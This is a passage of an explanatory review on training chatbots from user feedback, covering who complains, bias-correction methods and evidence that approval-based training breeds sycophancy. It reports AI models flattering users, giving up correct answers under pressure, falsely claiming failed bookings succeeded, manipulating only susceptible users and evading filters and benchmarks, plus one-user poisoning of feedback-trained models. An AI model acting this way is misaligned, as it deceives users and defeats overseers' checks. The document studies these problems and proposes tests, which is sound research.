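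There is less evidence on language and politeness, but both can affect c, the chance that a dissatisfied user objects multiplied by the chance that the software recognises the objection. Suppose 30 percent of dissatisfied users object in any language, but the software recognises 80 percent of objections in English and 40 percent in Thai. Then c is 24 percent in English and 12 percent in Thai, so the same amount of dissatisfaction produces half as many recorded objections in Thai, and the chatbot looks better there than it should. Sharma and colleagues interviewed some people who knew what they wanted but couldn't put it into words, which is presumably harder to do in a second language.

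### Skilled users, heavy users and people who find the button

Complaints come disproportionately from people who are good at using chatbots. *A paradox of AI fluency* (Potts and Sudhof, 2026) used language models to label about 27,000 conversations from a larger version of WildChat for user skill and failures. Failures appeared in 64 percent of conversations with the most skilled users and 24 percent of those with the least skilled, partly because skilled users attempted harder tasks. But 59 percent of the most skilled users' failures were visible, compared with 12 percent for the least skilled. So about 38 in 100 conversations with the most skilled users had a visible failure, compared with about 3 in 100 with the least skilled.

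Some of this thirteenfold gap comes from how skill was labeled. The model that rated skill treated repeated refinement as a sign of skill and passive acceptance as a sign of a lack of it, so people who pushed back were more likely to be rated skilled. The cause hardly matters to a trainer, because the complaints still come mostly from people who push back.

A few sources can also supply a large share of a log. Potts and Sudhof estimate that more than 200,000 conversations in this version of WildChat came from what looks like a single operator, who used the free service to run a character in group chats for the game Blockman Go. These made up 6 percent of their sample. Another 16 percent were variations on one viral prompt for Midjourney, an image generator. They left both groups out of most of their analysis, but anyone who drew training conversations at random would include them.

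It is harder to say who uses the feedback buttons. *Constraining Participation* (Cooper and Zafiroglu, 2024) surveyed 526 ChatGPT users who had submitted feedback. More than three-quarters were aged 18 to 34, and 63 percent were men. The survey had no comparison group of users who had never submitted feedback, and it recruited partly through forums for AI developers, so these figures may reflect the recruitment more than who gives feedback. *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI* (Frik, Bernd and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 32 products that ask for feedback and found that the tools were often hard to find and used unclear terms, which probably favours people who already know where to look.

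### Whose conversations a company may use

Consent rules remove some users from the data before anyone looks for feedback. OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, updated in March 2026, says the company trains on ChatGPT conversations unless users opt out. This default covers personal accounts on the Free, Plus and Pro plans. OpenAI's *What if I want to keep my history on* says that, by default, the company doesn't train on data from its business, enterprise and education plans or from software that uses its models directly.

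Under Anthropic's *Updates to our consumer terms* (2025), existing users had to choose a training setting by October 8, 2025, to keep using Claude. The new terms cover only new or resumed chats, which the company keeps for five years if the user allows training. *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage* (Wheeler, 2025) describes this as a move from opt-in to opt-out, because the company may use the data unless the user turns the setting off. Anthropic says in *Is my data used for model training* that it doesn't use incognito chats to improve Claude.

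These rules probably leave out many people who use a chatbot at work, whose complaints may be about contracts or internal software more often than stories. People who opt out may also differ from those who don't, for instance by discussing more private matters.

People who have opted out of training can still rate an answer, and OpenAI may then train on the whole conversation. The only new conversations it can train on from these users are therefore ones they rated. Mixing these with everyone else's would make ratings look more common than they are.

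### Estimating the missing complaints

When users say nothing or move on without comment, a trainer can at least treat that as no clear verdict, as Kongsilp did in the simulated shop. The model then learns nothing from these users.

Inverse propensity weighting, which search engines use to correct for results nobody saw, would rank the two versions correctly. Dividing A's 6 percent by 0.3 gives 20 percent, and dividing B's 3 percent by 0.1 gives 30 percent. However, the trainer has to know the two probabilities, 0.3 and 0.1, to use this method.

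Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, try to estimate such chances from the log itself. Their main example is copying an answer, which happens only if the user likes the answer and is also inclined to copy it. If p is the chance that the user likes an answer and t the chance that they are inclined to copy, the chance that they liked an answer they didn't copy is

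p × (1 − t) / (1 − p × t)

Suppose users like 60 percent of answers (p = 0.6). For factual questions, they might copy 80 percent of the answers they like (t = 0.8). An uncopied answer then has a 23 percent chance of having been liked, so a missing copy is a bad sign. In casual chat, they might copy only 5 percent of the answers they like (t = 0.05). The chance is then 59 percent, so a missing copy means almost nothing. The reward model learns from each uncopied answer as partly liked and partly disliked, in these proportions.

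Wang and colleagues prove that this method removes the bias if the estimated proportions are correct. However, the log records only how often people copy, which is p × t. A copying rate of 12 percent could come from 60 percent approval and a t of 0.2, or from 20 percent approval and a t of 0.6. The method also assumes that, for a given request and answer, liking the answer doesn't make a user more inclined to act. It improved reward models in tests, but those tests used copying simulated from annotated data.

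Morandi and Viswanathan instead add assumptions from outside the log. They assume that about 7 percent of satisfied users click a button, that dissatisfied users are about 2.5 times as likely to do so, and that both figures can vary by topic. To test this method, they took answers that GPT-4 had scored and simulated users who rated only some of them. Of these answers, 62.5 percent counted as good. The table shows how far each estimate was from the true share of good answers, in percentage points.

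| How much likelier dissatisfied users were to respond | Plain average of ratings | Adjusted for topic | With assumed response rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equally likely | 2.5 | 0.2 | 12.5 |
| Up to 3 times | 18.0 | 11.8 | 4.4 |
| Up to 10 times | 36.3 | 24.6 | 7.7 |
| Up to 30 times | 43.0 | 31.2 | 12.9 |

The assumptions help when the bias is strong but do harm when there is none. They also suited this test unusually well, because the simulated response rates of satisfied users averaged exactly 7 percent.

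A company would have to set its own figures for response rates, and the paper's recipe for doing so assumes that about half of all answers are good. If 5 percent of answers get a thumbs-up and 10 percent get a thumbs-down, the recipe suggests response rates of 10 percent for good answers and 20 percent for bad ones. Putting these rates back into the equations gives 50 percent good answers, the same share the recipe assumed at the start. The margins of error are more informative, since they included the true value in all 50 repeated simulations, but they were typically about 40 percentage points wide.

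### Collecting what the log lacks

Other remedies require new data. The simplest is to compare how often the same user complains about each version. Someone who complains about half of all bad answers would complain after 10 percent of A's answers and 15 percent of B's, which correctly ranks A above B. This assumes that each user is equally likely to object to a bad answer from either version, so it fails if B's mistakes are harder to spot. It also provides no information about people who never complain.

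Asking randomly chosen users for a rating brings in some of the silent ones. The company can also estimate c by checking how many of those who say they were dissatisfied had complained without being asked. But if only 600 of 1,000 people reply and 120 of them are dissatisfied, the true figure for all 1,000 could be anywhere from 12 to 52 percent. Narrowing that range means assuming that those who reply resemble those who don't. This assumption can matter a good deal. In research on recommender systems, *Collaborative Filtering and the Missing at Random Assumption* (2012) found that modelling why ratings were missing significantly improved predictions for real users.

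Randomly varying the answers addresses a different gap. Once a chatbot has learned to avoid some kind of answer, users can no longer react to it, so the trainer can't tell from the log whether avoiding it was a mistake. Occasionally giving users an alternative keeps those reactions coming, though some of the answers will be worse. To compare the alternatives, the trainer still has to assume that users are equally ready to object to each.

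Checking correctness directly needs the fewest assumptions about users. Suppose experts grade 300 random answers from each version, including answers that drew no reaction. They might find 60 bad answers from A, 18 of which drew complaints, and 90 from B, 9 of which drew complaints. This gives both b and c. Samples of this size would detect a difference between rates of bad answers of 20 and 30 percent about four times in five, so the check takes little effort compared with collecting millions of conversations. It assumes that the experts can recognise a bad answer, which is reasonable for code or dates but less so for a poem.

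### When retraining changes who complains

Even good estimates of c go out of date, because training on complaints changes which mistakes remain. Suppose 1,000 answers contain 100 obvious errors and 100 subtle ones. If users object to half of the obvious errors and 5 percent of the subtle ones, the log contains 55 complaints. If retraining then removes 80 of the obvious errors, complaints fall by 73 percent, to 15, but errors fall by only 40 percent, to 120.

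If retraining only makes those 80 errors harder to notice, the chatbot is wrong as often as before, but complaints still fall, to 19. The chatbot then has fewer complaints to learn from in the next round of training. People who gave up on the chatbot also drop out of later logs, which leaves the more satisfied and more persistent users.

Simulations can miss changes in how many users give feedback. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024) trained models on the best and worst sixteenths of simulated conversations, as a stand-in for real users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. This choice reflects the idea that people react to extremes, but it means the same share of conversations gets feedback in every round, even if the model gets better at hiding its mistakes.

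### When a few users speak for everyone

If most people stay silent, those who give feedback have more influence, and some may abuse it. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) found that one user without special access could change a feedback-trained model's answers for everyone, including answers about facts. The model's general abilities did not suffer, so an ordinary benchmark might not reveal the change. The experiments used small open models, so they don't show how vulnerable large commercial chatbots are.

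An obvious defence is to limit how much any one account can contribute. This would also have reduced the weight of the Blockman Go operator, but it fails if one person controls many accounts. Judging people by their whole record, as Ju and colleagues did, helps against users who are often wrong, but not against every kind of troll.

*Learning to love diligent trolls* (2023) has several users label the same message and estimates each user's labelling pattern. Someone who consistently gives the wrong label is then useful, because the system can learn to reverse their labels. The method worked even when consistent trolls were in the majority, but less well when the majority labelled at random. Most chatbot answers have only one reader, so to use this method a company would have to show some answers to several people.

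Other defences make training more tolerant of false labels. Bukharin, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, treat wrong labels as rare outliers and prove that their method can identify these labels if the number of them grows more slowly than the dataset. A constant 5 percent of wrong labels would break that condition. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) proposes training that withstands a limited number of reversed preferences, including malicious ones, but the trainer has to guess the limit.

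Like filters that remove suspicious users, these methods can discard honest but unusual feedback, such as a correct complaint from one of the few users who write in Thai.

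## Evidence that training on user approval produces appeasement

Users sometimes approve of an answer for reasons other than its quality, for example because it says they are right. Training on approval makes whatever earns approval more common. A chatbot trained this way should therefore become more helpful, but also more agreeable and flattering unless something else in its training penalises those traits.

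Suppose users ask a chatbot about a mistaken belief they hold, and they approve of its answer 55 percent of the time when it correctly disagrees and 70 percent of the time when it mistakenly agrees. At first the chatbot disagrees in 80 of 100 such conversations, so users approve of 44 disagreements and 14 agreements. If the trainer fine-tunes the chatbot on the approved answers, 24 percent of its training examples are mistaken agreements, up from 20 percent of its original answers. If the chatbot reproduces those proportions and the trainer repeats the process, mistaken agreements become the majority after six rounds and reach 74 percent after ten. Over those ten rounds, approval rises from 58 to 66 percent, so the chatbot seems to have improved.

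Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derive a similar result for training that maximises a reward while limiting how far the model moves from its starting point. In the simplest case, where all agreements earn one reward and all corrections another, training multiplies the odds of agreement by

exp(β × (reward for agreement − reward for correction))

where β is the strength of the training. With rewards of 0.70 and 0.55 and a β of 10, the odds rise by a factor of about 4.5, and mistaken agreements go from 20 to 53 percent in one step. A chatbot that never agrees with the false belief at the start doesn't change, because training has no mistaken agreements to amplify.

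A reward model doesn't always score agreement higher on average when people prefer it overall. Standard reward models learn from comparisons between responses, and a lopsided preference produces a larger difference in score than a narrow one. Suppose people prefer agreement to correction 60 percent of the time in nine comparisons out of ten, but only 1 percent of the time in the tenth, where agreeing would be dangerous. Agreement then wins 54 percent of the time overall, but a reward model that fits these preferences exactly gives corrections a slightly higher average score.

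Shapira and colleagues also measured real reward models. For each question, they generated 64 answers that went along with a user's mistake and 64 that corrected it. Public reward models scored the agreeing answers higher on average for roughly 30 to 40 percent of questions. When the researchers used a reward model to select the highest-scoring of several answers, sycophancy rose on those questions and fell on the others.

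### Do people prefer agreement?

An early study, *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023), found that people were more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's beliefs, even after accounting for truthfulness and other qualities.

Later work found a smaller and less consistent preference. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) had a language model grade how much each answer in three preference datasets agreed with the user, and whether the user's claim was valid. For invalid claims about morals or personal conflicts, the last column of the table gives the share of comparisons in which people preferred the more agreeable answer, minus the share in which they preferred the less agreeable one.

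| Dataset | Who chose | Chose more agreeable answer | Chose less agreeable answer | Difference for invalid moral claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Paid workers | 35.5% | 24.9% | +3.4 points |
| Chatbot Arena | Users of a comparison site | 28.4% | 19.8% | +23.4 points |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | 15.8% | 14.3% | −2.3 points |

In the remaining comparisons, the two answers were equally agreeable. Much of the preference for agreement is also harmless, because it appears when the user is right. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the data weaken the simple explanation that people teach models to flatter by generally preferring agreement.

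Chatbot Arena is the most relevant of the three to follow-up messages, because its voters judge answers to their own requests. They also show by far the largest preference for agreement with invalid moral claims. This fits a conjecture by Shapira and colleagues that feedback is more sycophantic when the person who wrote the request also judges the answer, since that person may believe the mistake in the request. But the datasets also differ in their requests, models and instructions, so the comparison doesn't test the conjecture.

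### Experiments on flattery

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 people in total. In two, participants imagined having done something that Reddit users had judged wrong, then read a reply that either took their side or told them they were in the wrong. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds.

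Participants rated the sycophantic replies 9 to 15 percent higher in quality (0.46 points on a seven-point scale in the live experiment) and said they were more likely to return to the sycophantic chatbot. But in the live experiment, it also left them about one point more convinced that they had been right and half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. When participants wrote to the other person in the conflict, 50 percent apologised or admitted fault after sycophantic replies, compared with 75 percent after critical ones.

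The comparison exaggerates how much people like flattery in ordinary use, because it had no neutral condition. Cheng and colleagues (2025) report in the preprint that they instructed one version of the live chatbot to treat the user's actions as justified and the other to treat them as unjustified and morally unacceptable. Participants had recalled ambiguous conflicts, so some of them were presumably in the right and had good reason to give a lower rating to a chatbot that condemned them. The two experiments with imagined conflicts avoid this problem, since other people had already judged the behaviour wrong, but the participants hadn't done it themselves.

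*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) tested GPT-5.4-mini with instructions to be objective, mildly sycophantic or strongly sycophantic, and as an ordinary chatbot with no such instructions. All four versions did about equally well on neutral knowledge questions. When a simulated user repeatedly argued for a wrong answer on another set of questions, the versions differed greatly in how often they still ended with the right one. Two hundred people then each discussed policy questions, such as a four-day working week, with one of the versions.

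| Version | Right answer after repeated challenges |
|---|---|
| Objective | 81.9% |
| No special instructions | 59.6% |
| Mildly sycophantic | 44.7% |
| Strongly sycophantic | 8.7% |

People rated their satisfaction with the objective version at 3.76 out of 5 on average, compared with 4.41 for the ordinary version. They also found the objective version less respectful and less trustworthy. But neither sycophantic version scored significantly higher than the ordinary one. In a separate study with 198 people, the versions gave feedback on emails, and the quality of the finished emails did not differ detectably between versions.

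Policy questions have no right answer, so these ratings don't show that people prefer mistakes. The objective version may also have used a colder tone when it disagreed, and Naveed and Fain did not test the effect of tone separately. Cheng and colleagues did vary tone, and a warmer style didn't change how sycophancy affected participants' judgments of their own behaviour.

*Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026) also suggests that people like validation only up to a point. Participants judged replies to personal and workplace conflicts at five levels, from critical to extremely sycophantic. Ratings rose from critical to neutral or affirmative replies, then fell as the replies became sycophantic. This would explain why Cheng and colleagues found a clear preference when the alternative was condemnation, while Naveed and Fain found none when the alternative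 was an ordinary chatbot. Training on approval might therefore stop short of gross flattery, but a chatbot can be much less flattering than that and still abandon correct answers, as the ordinary chatbot did.

### Deference before any training on preferences

Models also defer to users for reasons unrelated to user approval. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 versions of open models, from base models that had only learned to predict text to finished chatbots. When a question included a claim such as "I think the answer is B", every base model moved towards the suggested answer. The base models also gave more weight to a professor than to an unreliable source, so they had learned this kind of deference from ordinary text.

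Dropping an answer after the user objects has a different origin. Base models mostly kept their answers when told, "Are you sure? I don't think that's right." Every version trained further gave up its answers more often than its base model. Some of these versions had been fine-tuned only on example answers, not on anyone's preferences. A trainer who finds that a chatbot gives in to objections therefore can't assume that training on approval caused it without comparing the chatbot with the same model before that training.

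Even that comparison can mislead if it only counts changed answers. Yao and colleagues point out that a model changes its answer when the user's claim outweighs the model's initial preference for that answer. Training that makes a model more confident can therefore reduce the number of changed answers even if the model gives the user's claim as much weight as before.

### Simulated users who reward harm

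In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues compared a chatbot's behaviour before and after training. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chatbot with safety training, and repeatedly trained it with KTO on ratings from simulated users. The users talked about personal problems, asked for help with bookings, sought advice about risky behaviour or raised political questions.

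Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds in all four settings. The chatbot encouraged users who wanted to drink or steal and endorsed even extreme political views. In one setting, the booking tool always failed. Users couldn't see this and tended to give low ratings when the chatbot admitted it, so the chatbot learned to say that the booking had gone through. Larger models from another family, Gemma 2, also became more harmful.

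Williams and colleagues then changed the personal-problem setting so that only a small share of users would reward encouragement of harmful behaviour. Even when this share was 2 percent, the chatbot learned to encourage those users and behaved appropriately with the rest. It identified them from background information that described them as gullible or dependent, and other cues also worked.

An invented example shows how a small group of users can be enough for training to produce appeasement. Suppose 2 percent of users are susceptible, and encouraging a bad habit raises their ratings by five points but lowers everyone else's by five. Encouraging everyone would lower the average rating by 4.8 points, so training would discourage it. Encouraging only the susceptible users would raise the average by 0.1 points without changing anyone else's ratings, so training would favor it. Selecting conversations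 with extreme ratings for training can increase the group's influence. If all the susceptible users gave top ratings, they could supply almost a third of the best-rated sixteenth of conversations.

Safeguards did not reliably prevent the harm. Mixing in standard safety data had little effect on the harmful behaviour, even when it made up 75 percent of the training data. It did improve scores on safety benchmarks, which made the chatbot look safer than it was. Using GPT-4o-mini to remove harmful conversations before training often helped, but in the booking setting the chatbot switched from lying about bookings to talking users out of them, for instance by raising doubts about the weather at their destination. The filter was less likely to catch this.

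Scores on public benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity often changed little after training, and did not change when only 2 percent of users were susceptible. A benchmark without the cues that identify susceptible users is unlikely to trigger the behaviour.

The simulated users were prompted to reward harm in most of these settings, so the experiments don't show how often real users would do so. In the risky-behaviour setting, for example, users who took the harmful advice had a good experience and then rated the chatbot more highly, which Williams and colleagues call unrealistic. The booking result depends less on unusual users, because anyone who can't see that a booking failed may thank the chatbot. Kongsilp's simulated customers likewise thanked an agent that falsely claimed to have changed their orders.

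### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

The best-known case from a deployed system is an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, that OpenAI finished releasing on April 25, 2025. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's instructions on April 27 and began restoring the previous version on April 28.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update combined several changes, including better use of memory, fresher data and an additional reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that these changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It adds that user feedback can favour agreeable answers and probably amplified the shift. OpenAI's earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says that the company had focused too much on short-term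 feedback.

OpenAI's account is credible evidence that user ratings can contribute to appeasement in a real product, but it doesn't show how much they contributed. OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment, and each of the changes had looked beneficial when tested alone. The account doesn't include a comparison with a model trained with all the other changes but not the new reward, which would have isolated the reward's effect.

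OpenAI's reasons for releasing the update are much clearer. In an A/B test, the small number of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. The test measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between answers and patterns of use, so it rewarded the same agreeable answers as the training did. Some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and relied on the favourable user data.

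Afterwards, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and could block a release over a model's behaviour even if its A/B test results were good. It also planned an optional early testing phase and wanted to give long-term satisfaction more weight.

The behaviour predated that update and also appeared in other companies' models. Cheng and colleagues tested 11 models from several companies, including a version of GPT-4o from before the update, and found that on average the models endorsed users' actions 49 percent more often than people did. The behaviour was still present in 2026, since the ordinary chatbot in Naveed and Fain's study, a later OpenAI model, showed it too. Neither study can show what role user ratings played in training these models.

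### From ratings to written replies

Nearly all this evidence comes from ratings and comparisons. Training on users' written replies could produce less appeasement, because most of these replies are complaints and many complaints point out real errors. When a user correctly writes, "No, it's Tuesday, not Thursday," the chatbot can please the user only by being accurate.

The same message has the opposite effect when the user is wrong. Suppose a user pastes in a plumber's message that gives the day as Tuesday, but the user remembers it as Thursday. The chatbot writes a notice for Tuesday, the user objects, the chatbot changes the day and the user says thanks. Splitting this conversation into (x, y, o) triples marks the correct notice as bad and the wrong one as good. Because x in the second triple includes the objection, training on that triple also rewards the chatbot for giving in. Logs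 probably contain many such cases. Yao and colleagues found that when an objection included another answer, most models with later training gave up firmly held answers about as often as loosely held ones.

Whether complaints teach accuracy or appeasement depends on how often the user is right. Suppose a chatbot and its users disagree about a fact 1,000 times, and users object half the time. If users are right in 700 of the disagreements, the log contains 350 justified complaints and 150 unjustified ones. If a more accurate chatbot replaces it and users are right in only 200 of 1,000 disagreements, the log contains 100 justified complaints and 400 unjustified ones. Complaints about facts could become worse training data as chatbots improve. With either chatbot, users rarely complain about false answers they agree with.

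Praise is more likely to push a model towards appeasement, since people can be grateful for a pleasant answer without checking it. Praise is rare in the public logs, so its influence is limited when a trainer uses all the feedback. It has much more influence when the trainer fine-tunes only on praised answers, some of which users praised for complying with harmful requests. Complaints about refusals also push models towards compliance, as they did with Peng and colleagues' reward model.

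Some users dislike flattery and could complain about that too. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) examines how people discuss sycophancy in ChatGPT. Some of these people blamed training that rewards agreement, and others thought the company was trying to keep users engaged. But people who discuss the problem elsewhere may not mention it to the chatbot, and those who don't notice the flattery can't object to it.

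Dissatisfaction with a blunt chatbot may not show up in simple measures such as conversation length. In Naveed and Fain's study, people discussing policy had about as many exchanges with the objective version (3.57 on average) as with the strongly sycophantic one (3.28), even though they liked the objective version less. A trainer using conversation length as a proxy for satisfaction would have found no significant difference between the two.

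No published study appears to have trained a model on real follow-up messages and measured appeasement before and after. The existing training studies mostly test how well models follow instructions, answer questions or score with an LLM judge.

Such a test would be fairly simple. Researchers could train one copy of a model on real follow-ups and another on the same answers with the follow-ups shuffled between conversations. They would then challenge correct answers from both copies and from the original model, and count how often each changed its answer. They should also challenge wrong answers, since a model that never changes its answer would otherwise get a perfect score.

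### Feedback after the consequences

One remedy is to ask for feedback once people know how the advice turned out. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested this with chatbots that advised simulated customers on shopping, restaurants and courses. In the shopping task, the chatbot could see the features of three products, but the customer had to ask about them. A purchase that didn't meet the customer's requirement scored −1, and buying nothing scored 0. A suitable purchase scored the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid, so paying $800 when a $600 product would have met the requirement scored 0.75.

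When the chatbot was trained on feedback given straight after the conversation, satisfaction rose steadily while purchase scores fell below zero. In one example, it told a customer who wanted an 8K television that two sets were 8K when neither was. Liang and colleagues then had a language model simulate what happened after the purchase and show the outcome to the simulated customer before asking for feedback. With this hindsight method, purchase scores and satisfaction both rose. The hindsight-trained model also became more truthful on a general benchmark, despite being trained only on shopping, while the model trained on immediate feedback became less truthful. In a study with real participants, the hindsight method also produced better purchase outcomes and higher satisfaction.

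The method works because the chatbot's sales talk can't change the simulated outcome. That outcome depends only on whether the television has 8K resolution, which is easy to look up. Simulating whether someone later regretted a decision about a relationship would be much harder.

Chat logs already contain some feedback given in hindsight. A trainer could give more weight to "it works now", which a programmer usually writes after running the code, than to "thanks, I'll try it", which comes before. Cursor's measure of how long edits stay in the code also reflects what programmers do after using an answer.

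### Truth checks, agreement penalties and praise

Even a weak separate check for truth can reverse the drift in the opening example. If it removes more than about 21 percent of the approved mistaken agreements before training and leaves the correct disagreements alone, agreement no longer has an advantage, because 0.70 × 0.79 is about 0.55. If it also removes 10 percent of the correct disagreements, it has to remove about 29 percent of the mistaken agreements.

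This assumes that the check misses mistakes at random. In practice, it may keep missing the same kind of mistake, and training can then make that kind more common, as happened when the booking chatbot replaced lying with discouragement. Checks against real outcomes, like the one in Kongsilp's simulated shop, are safer.

Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever the chatbot agrees with a false belief. In the opening example, the right penalty is 0.15, the difference between the two approval rates. Both kinds of answer then receive a reward of 0.55, and training leaves mistaken agreements at 20 percent. They prove that this is the smallest change to the trained model that stops agreement from increasing, but they did not test the penalty. They cite Papadatos and Freedman (2024), who reduced sycophancy by subtracting a measure of agreement from the reward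 used to choose among several answers. The trainer needs software that recognises even implied agreement with false beliefs, and the chatbot may learn to exploit that software's mistakes.

Discounting praise is easier but doesn't solve the whole problem. Suppose the users in the opening example complain whenever they don't approve. Correct disagreements would then draw complaints 45 percent of the time and mistaken agreements only 30 percent, so training on complaints alone would still push the chatbot towards agreement. In 2026, Don-Yehiya and colleagues removed positive feedback, which avoids training on misleading thanks. A trainer also has to check whether the answers users object to were correct.

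A developer can also instruct a chatbot to value accuracy over agreement. In Naveed and Fain's tests, this raised accuracy under pressure from 59.6 to 81.9 percent without retraining. But it made people less satisfied, so a company that chose between versions by user approval would probably discard the instruction.

### Testing for appeasement before release

A release test has to distinguish appeasement from justified agreement. Bhattacharjee and colleagues built one with 3,298 messages from invented users, each containing a claim already labelled as deserving a challenge or not. Their grading software matched human judgments on about 92 percent of answers in one check and 93 percent in another.

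They used it to test 14 models with and without a profile of the user. Putting the matching profile just before the message raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points. This effect matters for methods that learn from a user's history, such as Jin and colleagues' method of giving their model personas. A developer who tests a chatbot without user profiles would miss it.

The test should also include conversations like those used in training, since Williams and colleagues found that general benchmarks missed behaviour aimed at a few users. A language model that inspected conversations from the training settings detected some of the harm, but it often missed subtler manipulation in the booking and risky-behaviour settings. Usually only the developer has access to such conversations, so outside testers would need its cooperation.
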